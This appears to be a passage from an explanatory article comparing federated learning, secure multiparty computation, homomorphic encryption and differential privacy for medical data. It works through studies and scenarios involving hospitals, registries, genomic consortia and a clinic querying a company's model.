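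The two test centres recorded only 44 deaths and fewer relapses of either kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. When the researchers left out each of the 14 centres in turn and tested on it, the federated models averaged between 0.66 and 0.69. The comparison supports training on more patients, but it gives no reason to prefer federated learning to MPC, which could fit the same regression to the same 1,428 people.

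Data locality, where each institution keeps control of its own data, does not limit what the exchanged results reveal, but Theophanous and colleagues write that it ensures patient privacy in federated learning. Many other projects rely on data locality alone, including 36 of the 68 studies that Shi, Li and Cai (2026) reviewed in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*. Only six were real deployments across separate institutions.

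For published work on cancer imaging, Shi and colleagues' count contradicts the claim in *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) that federated learning with differential privacy and secure aggregation is "now standard in biomedical deployments". A few unpublished hospital systems may be better protected. A hospital invited to join a federation should ask which protections are switched on.

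Some projects also control which algorithms can run on the data. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, the participating sites must approve an algorithm before it can run on their scans. This keeps unapproved programs away from the data, but an approved program still sends out updates, which may leak information about the scans.

### Encryption and noise on Swedish records

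*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease* compares several arrangements on the same task, which was to predict from national Swedish registers which of 660,427 people would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. Each model had only ten inputs, such as age, sex, diabetes and certain medicines. The logistic regression had 11 weights and the neural network had 66.

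| Training method | Network: AUC | Network: cases found | Regression: AUC | Regression: cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 16.6% | 0.670 | 20.5% |
| Plain federated learning | 0.680 | 18.4% | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Federated, encrypted updates | 0.686 | 19.0% | 0.664 | 20.5% |
| Federated, noisy updates | 0.657 | 7.9% | 0.623 | 1.8% |

Encryption left accuracy essentially unchanged, as expected, because the server still computes nearly the same average. Noise did more harm than the AUC reflects. The noisy regression identified fewer than one in fifty of the people who went on to have a heart attack or heart failure. Detection fell partly because the model flagged fewer people overall, so a lower threshold would recover some of the cases.

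The noisy regression did not even provide useful privacy, because the researchers had set ε to 10,000. For the network they set it to 1, but the program added noise in each of 250 rounds. Privacy losses accumulate across rounds, so the guarantee for the whole run is weaker than ε = 1.

Encryption hides each county's update from the server, while noise limits what anyone can infer from the updates or the finished model. The researchers concluded that encryption suited their application better, but a project that needs both protections cannot choose between them by comparing accuracy.

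The encrypted network took about seven hours longer to train than the plain federated one, and adding noise lengthened the run by nearly as much. Encrypting and decrypting took only about 5 seconds over all 250 rounds, so most of the encrypted network's extra time must have another cause.

The researchers divided the records among four simulated counties according to population statistics, and no hospital took part in the test. Two technology companies ran one client each, and the other two clients ran on the same platform as the central server. Every client held the key for decrypting the averaged update, so the platform's administrator could probably have obtained it and read each county's contribution. To prevent this, real counties would have to run their clients on their own machines or use a key that no single client holds.

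### Genomes that stay at home

A genome-wide association study tests each of millions of genetic variants for a link with a disease or trait. The links are usually weak, so researchers need genomes from very large groups, but a genome identifies a person and contains some information about their relatives. *Secure and Federated Genome-Wide Association Studies for Biobank-Scale Datasets* (Cho, Froelicher and colleagues, 2022) presents SF-GWAS, a system designed for such studies. The final version appeared in *Nature Genetics* (Cho, Froelicher and colleagues, 2025).

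Each site keeps its genomes unencrypted on its own computers. It multiplies them by encrypted numbers, which takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers, and sends out only encrypted results. Homomorphic encryption is inefficient for divisions, square roots and comparisons, so the sites convert the intermediate results into secret shares, do these steps under MPC, and convert the results back. The sites can decrypt data only if they all cooperate.

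SF-GWAS keeps each dataset at its own site, as federated learning does, and keeps the inputs private, as MPC does. An earlier MPC system had to distribute whole datasets as secret shares. On data from 22,683 people in a study of an eye disease, the earlier system took 64.3 hours and sent 667 GB, while SF-GWAS took 4.6 hours and sent 174 GB. Both systems are available in *sfkit*, a web-based toolkit.

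Cho and colleagues divided the records of 31,293 people among the seven American institutions that had supplied them and looked for genetic variants linked to body mass index. Six of the seven datasets produced no significant results when analysed separately, and the seventh produced two. The joint analysis produced 73, 71 of which earlier studies had reported, and took 17.5 hours. An analysis of 275,812 people from the UK Biobank, a research database, took 5.3 days. The results closely matched those from pooled data.

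Cho and colleagues obtained their main results by simulating every site on cloud machines in one data centre. They also used an auxiliary machine for the computation, and real institutions would have to agree on who runs it. Ay and colleagues point out that the protocol assumes honest-but-curious parties, so a site that deliberately corrupted its contribution might go undetected. EPFL's *A new cryptography framework for secure genomic studies* describes a rollout across Europe, but EPFL, a Swiss university, helped develop the system.

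At the end, every site learns how strongly each variant correlates with the trait. Someone who already has a person's genome could combine millions of these correlations to test whether that person took part. Cho and colleagues consider differential privacy impractical here because protecting so many statistics would require too much noise.

The same division of labour helps less with a deep neural network. A site can multiply its readable data by encrypted weights in the first layer, but the results are encrypted, so every later layer has to compute on hidden values.

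### What to settle before choosing

Hospitals can rule out most unsuitable designs by answering seven questions before they look at any software.

| Question | How the answer affects the choice |
|---|---|
| Who must not learn what? | Secure aggregation hides single updates from the server. MPC can also hide the sums and the intermediate models. |
| Is the model itself secret? | Federated learning normally gives every client a readable copy. MPC can keep the weights in shares. |
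| Who receives the result? | A result for one trusted hospital may need no noise. A published model probably does. |
| How many sites take part? | With two, each can subtract its own contribution from any sum. |
| How large is the model? | MPC can train a regression or a small network. A large image model needs federated learning. |
| How are the data split? | Averaging works when sites hold different patients, but not when they hold different facts about the same patients. |
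| Who can run independent servers? | Without at least three independent operators, an honest-majority protocol offers little. |

A privacy requirement has to specify who must not learn what, so "Nobody may see our patients' data" is too vague. The hospitals in Munich and Rome were not to see each other's records, but the university's researcher could see summary tables. If the hospitals had also wanted to hide cells with one patient from the researcher, the protocol itself would have had to suppress small counts.

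An MPC study can add hospitals without adding servers. Ay and colleagues warn that MPC scales poorly beyond small consortia because communication grows with the square of the number of parties, but that applies when every hospital takes part in the computation. Ballhausen and colleagues note that three servers are enough for any number of hospitals, which then only have to upload their shares. However, every hospital has to trust the same three operators.

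### Two hospitals and a rare disease

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 24 patients with a rare disease and want to fit a joint logistic regression with a bias and ten facts about each patient. In federated learning, A could subtract its own contribution from each average and obtain B's gradient, even with secure aggregation. Each gradient has 11 numbers, so after 24 rounds A would have 24 · 11 = 264 equations. B's data has as many unknowns, since each of its 24 patients has ten facts and one outcome. The equations may be hard to solve, but B has no guarantee of that.

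The hospitals should use MPC instead and reveal only the final weights. They can run a two-party protocol themselves, generating their triples without a dealer, or bring in an independent institution to run a third server. Another option is homomorphic encryption with a key split between the hospitals, which *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) applies to survival analysis across sites. A regression this small is quick to fit.

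The final weights still leak one gradient. At the best fit, the gradients of all 48 patients add up to zero, because otherwise another step would improve the model. A can compute its own part of that sum at the final weights, and B's part must be the negative of it. If A's predicted risks add up to 1.3 more than its actual number of readmissions, B's must add up to 1.3 less than B's actual number. With MPC, A therefore learns 11 numbers in total instead of 11 per round.

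Differential privacy could add noise to these numbers, but enough noise to hide one patient among 48 would probably also hide the medical effect. Even without noise, Munich and Rome had too little data to establish a link between radiation dose and survival. The hospitals could instead round the weights before releasing them, which would help protect privacy but not guarantee it.

If several more hospitals joined, federated learning with secure aggregation would be more reasonable, because hospital A could then learn only the combined gradient of the others. If patients have consented to sharing pseudonymised records and the two hospitals trust each other, a pooled table under a strict contract would be simpler, and staff could check it for errors.

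### Twenty hospitals and an image model

Twenty hospitals that want to train a network to outline tumours on scans have little choice but to use federated learning, because training an image network of useful size entirely under MPC is still too slow. Federated learning works at this scale. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used it for brain tumours in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, and *OpenFL*, which describes the software, reports 71 clinical sites. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier brain tumour study in which federated learning reached 99 per cent of the performance of training on pooled scans.

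The 20 hospitals should add secure aggregation, so that the server can recover only the sum of their updates. If they want protection even when five of them collude with a malicious server, the threshold t must satisfy 2t > 20 + 5, so t must be at least 13. With t = 13, a round can still finish if seven hospitals drop out. The hospitals should also exchange public keys in advance and check that they have all received the same model, since otherwise the server could isolate one hospital's update.

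The server and all twenty hospitals would still see the sum of the updates and the new model in every round. Adding a hospital's update to nineteen others only partly hides it when the network has millions of weights. The finished model may also reveal that a patient with an unusual tumour was in the training data. Differential privacy would limit this, and it reduces accuracy less if the hospitals start from a network already trained on similar scans. They would have to measure how much accuracy drops for tumours, especially rare ones, before accepting it.

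If a public network can already turn each scan into a few hundred useful numbers, the hospitals need to train only a final layer. That layer is small enough for MPC or homomorphic encryption, which could hide the intermediate models as well. The choice would also change if the hospitals did not trust each other with the finished network, because federated learning gives all twenty a copy. If they suspected that one hospital might send false updates, they would have to weigh secure aggregation against the ability to inspect each update, or use a model small enough for zero-knowledge proofs.

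### A hospital and a registry

Shi and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has patients' MRI scans and a biobank that has the same patients' genomes. A simpler case is a hospital that knows its patients' test results and a cancer registry that knows which of them later died. In both cases the data are split vertically, so neither institution can compute a gradient alone.

For a regression, MPC is the better choice. The two institutions enter their records as secret shares, each with the person's identity number. For each pair of records, the protocol compares the numbers and produces a hidden 1 if they match and a hidden 0 if they don't. It multiplies the pair's gradient by this value, so mismatched pairs contribute nothing. Neither side learns which patients they have in common, which matters because an entry in the registry reveals a cancer diagnosis. With 2,000 hospital patients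 and 5,000 registry entries, comparing every pair would take 10 million comparisons, but methods that sort the records first need far fewer.

The hospital should receive a model that takes only the hospital's test results as input, with the registry's data used as the outcome during training. The hospital can then make predictions without the registry. If the model also needed the registry's data about each new patient, the registry would have to take part in every prediction, and the hospital might be able to work out that data from the predictions.

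Even this design can leak outcomes. At the best fit of an ordinary logistic regression, the predicted risks add up to the actual number of deaths, and the ages weighted by predicted risk add up to the total age of those who died. Suppose the hospital knows that only three patients matched, aged 50, 61 and 74, and calculates from the model that two died and that their ages add up to 124. The two must be the patients aged 50 and 74, because the other pairs add up to 111 and 135. With 40 patients there are about a trillion possible combinations of outcomes, few enough for a computer to search, and each test result added to the model gives another sum to check them against.

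Hiding the matches and rounding the weights make this attack harder, and differential privacy would formally limit the leak. A larger group also makes the attack harder, so the two institutions should agree on a minimum number of matches, have the protocol check it, and release nothing if there are too few.

If the hospital originally reported the cases to the registry, it already knows who is in it, so the institutions can match the patients openly and need to protect only the outcomes. If they wanted to combine scans and genomes in a large neural network, MPC would be too slow, and they would need vertical federated learning, with noise or encryption to protect the intermediate results they exchange. If the law allowed a trusted public body to link the records in a secure computing environment, that would be cheaper than either method, and its staff could look for mismatched identities,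 which MPC hides.

### A clinic and a company's model

A clinic wants to use a company's model to assess a patient. The clinic must not reveal the patient's data, and the company does not want to reveal the model's weights. Federated learning does not apply here because the company has already trained the model.

If the company will license a copy of its model, the clinic can run it locally, and the patient's data never leave the clinic. This protects the patient best, but the model is no longer secret from the clinic.

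If the company insists on keeping the model, the clinic can encrypt the patient's data and receive an encrypted prediction. Ay and colleagues consider such predictions the most effective use of homomorphic encryption, though they estimate that fully homomorphic operations are 10 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary ones. The combination of homomorphic encryption and MPC described earlier can return a prediction from a small neural network within seconds over a good connection.

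The company still learns when the clinic asks for predictions and how many it asks for, and the clinic can use the answers to copy the model. The company can slow the copying by returning only a risk category and limiting the number of queries. In most current systems, the clinic also has to trust the company to run the agreed model.

A large language model would change the choice, because computing one answer privately could take hours. The clinic could then run an open model on its own machines, or use a service on trusted hardware if it trusts the chip's manufacturer. It could also send the record in readable form under a data processing contract, which gives the patient legal protection, but the company could still read everything.
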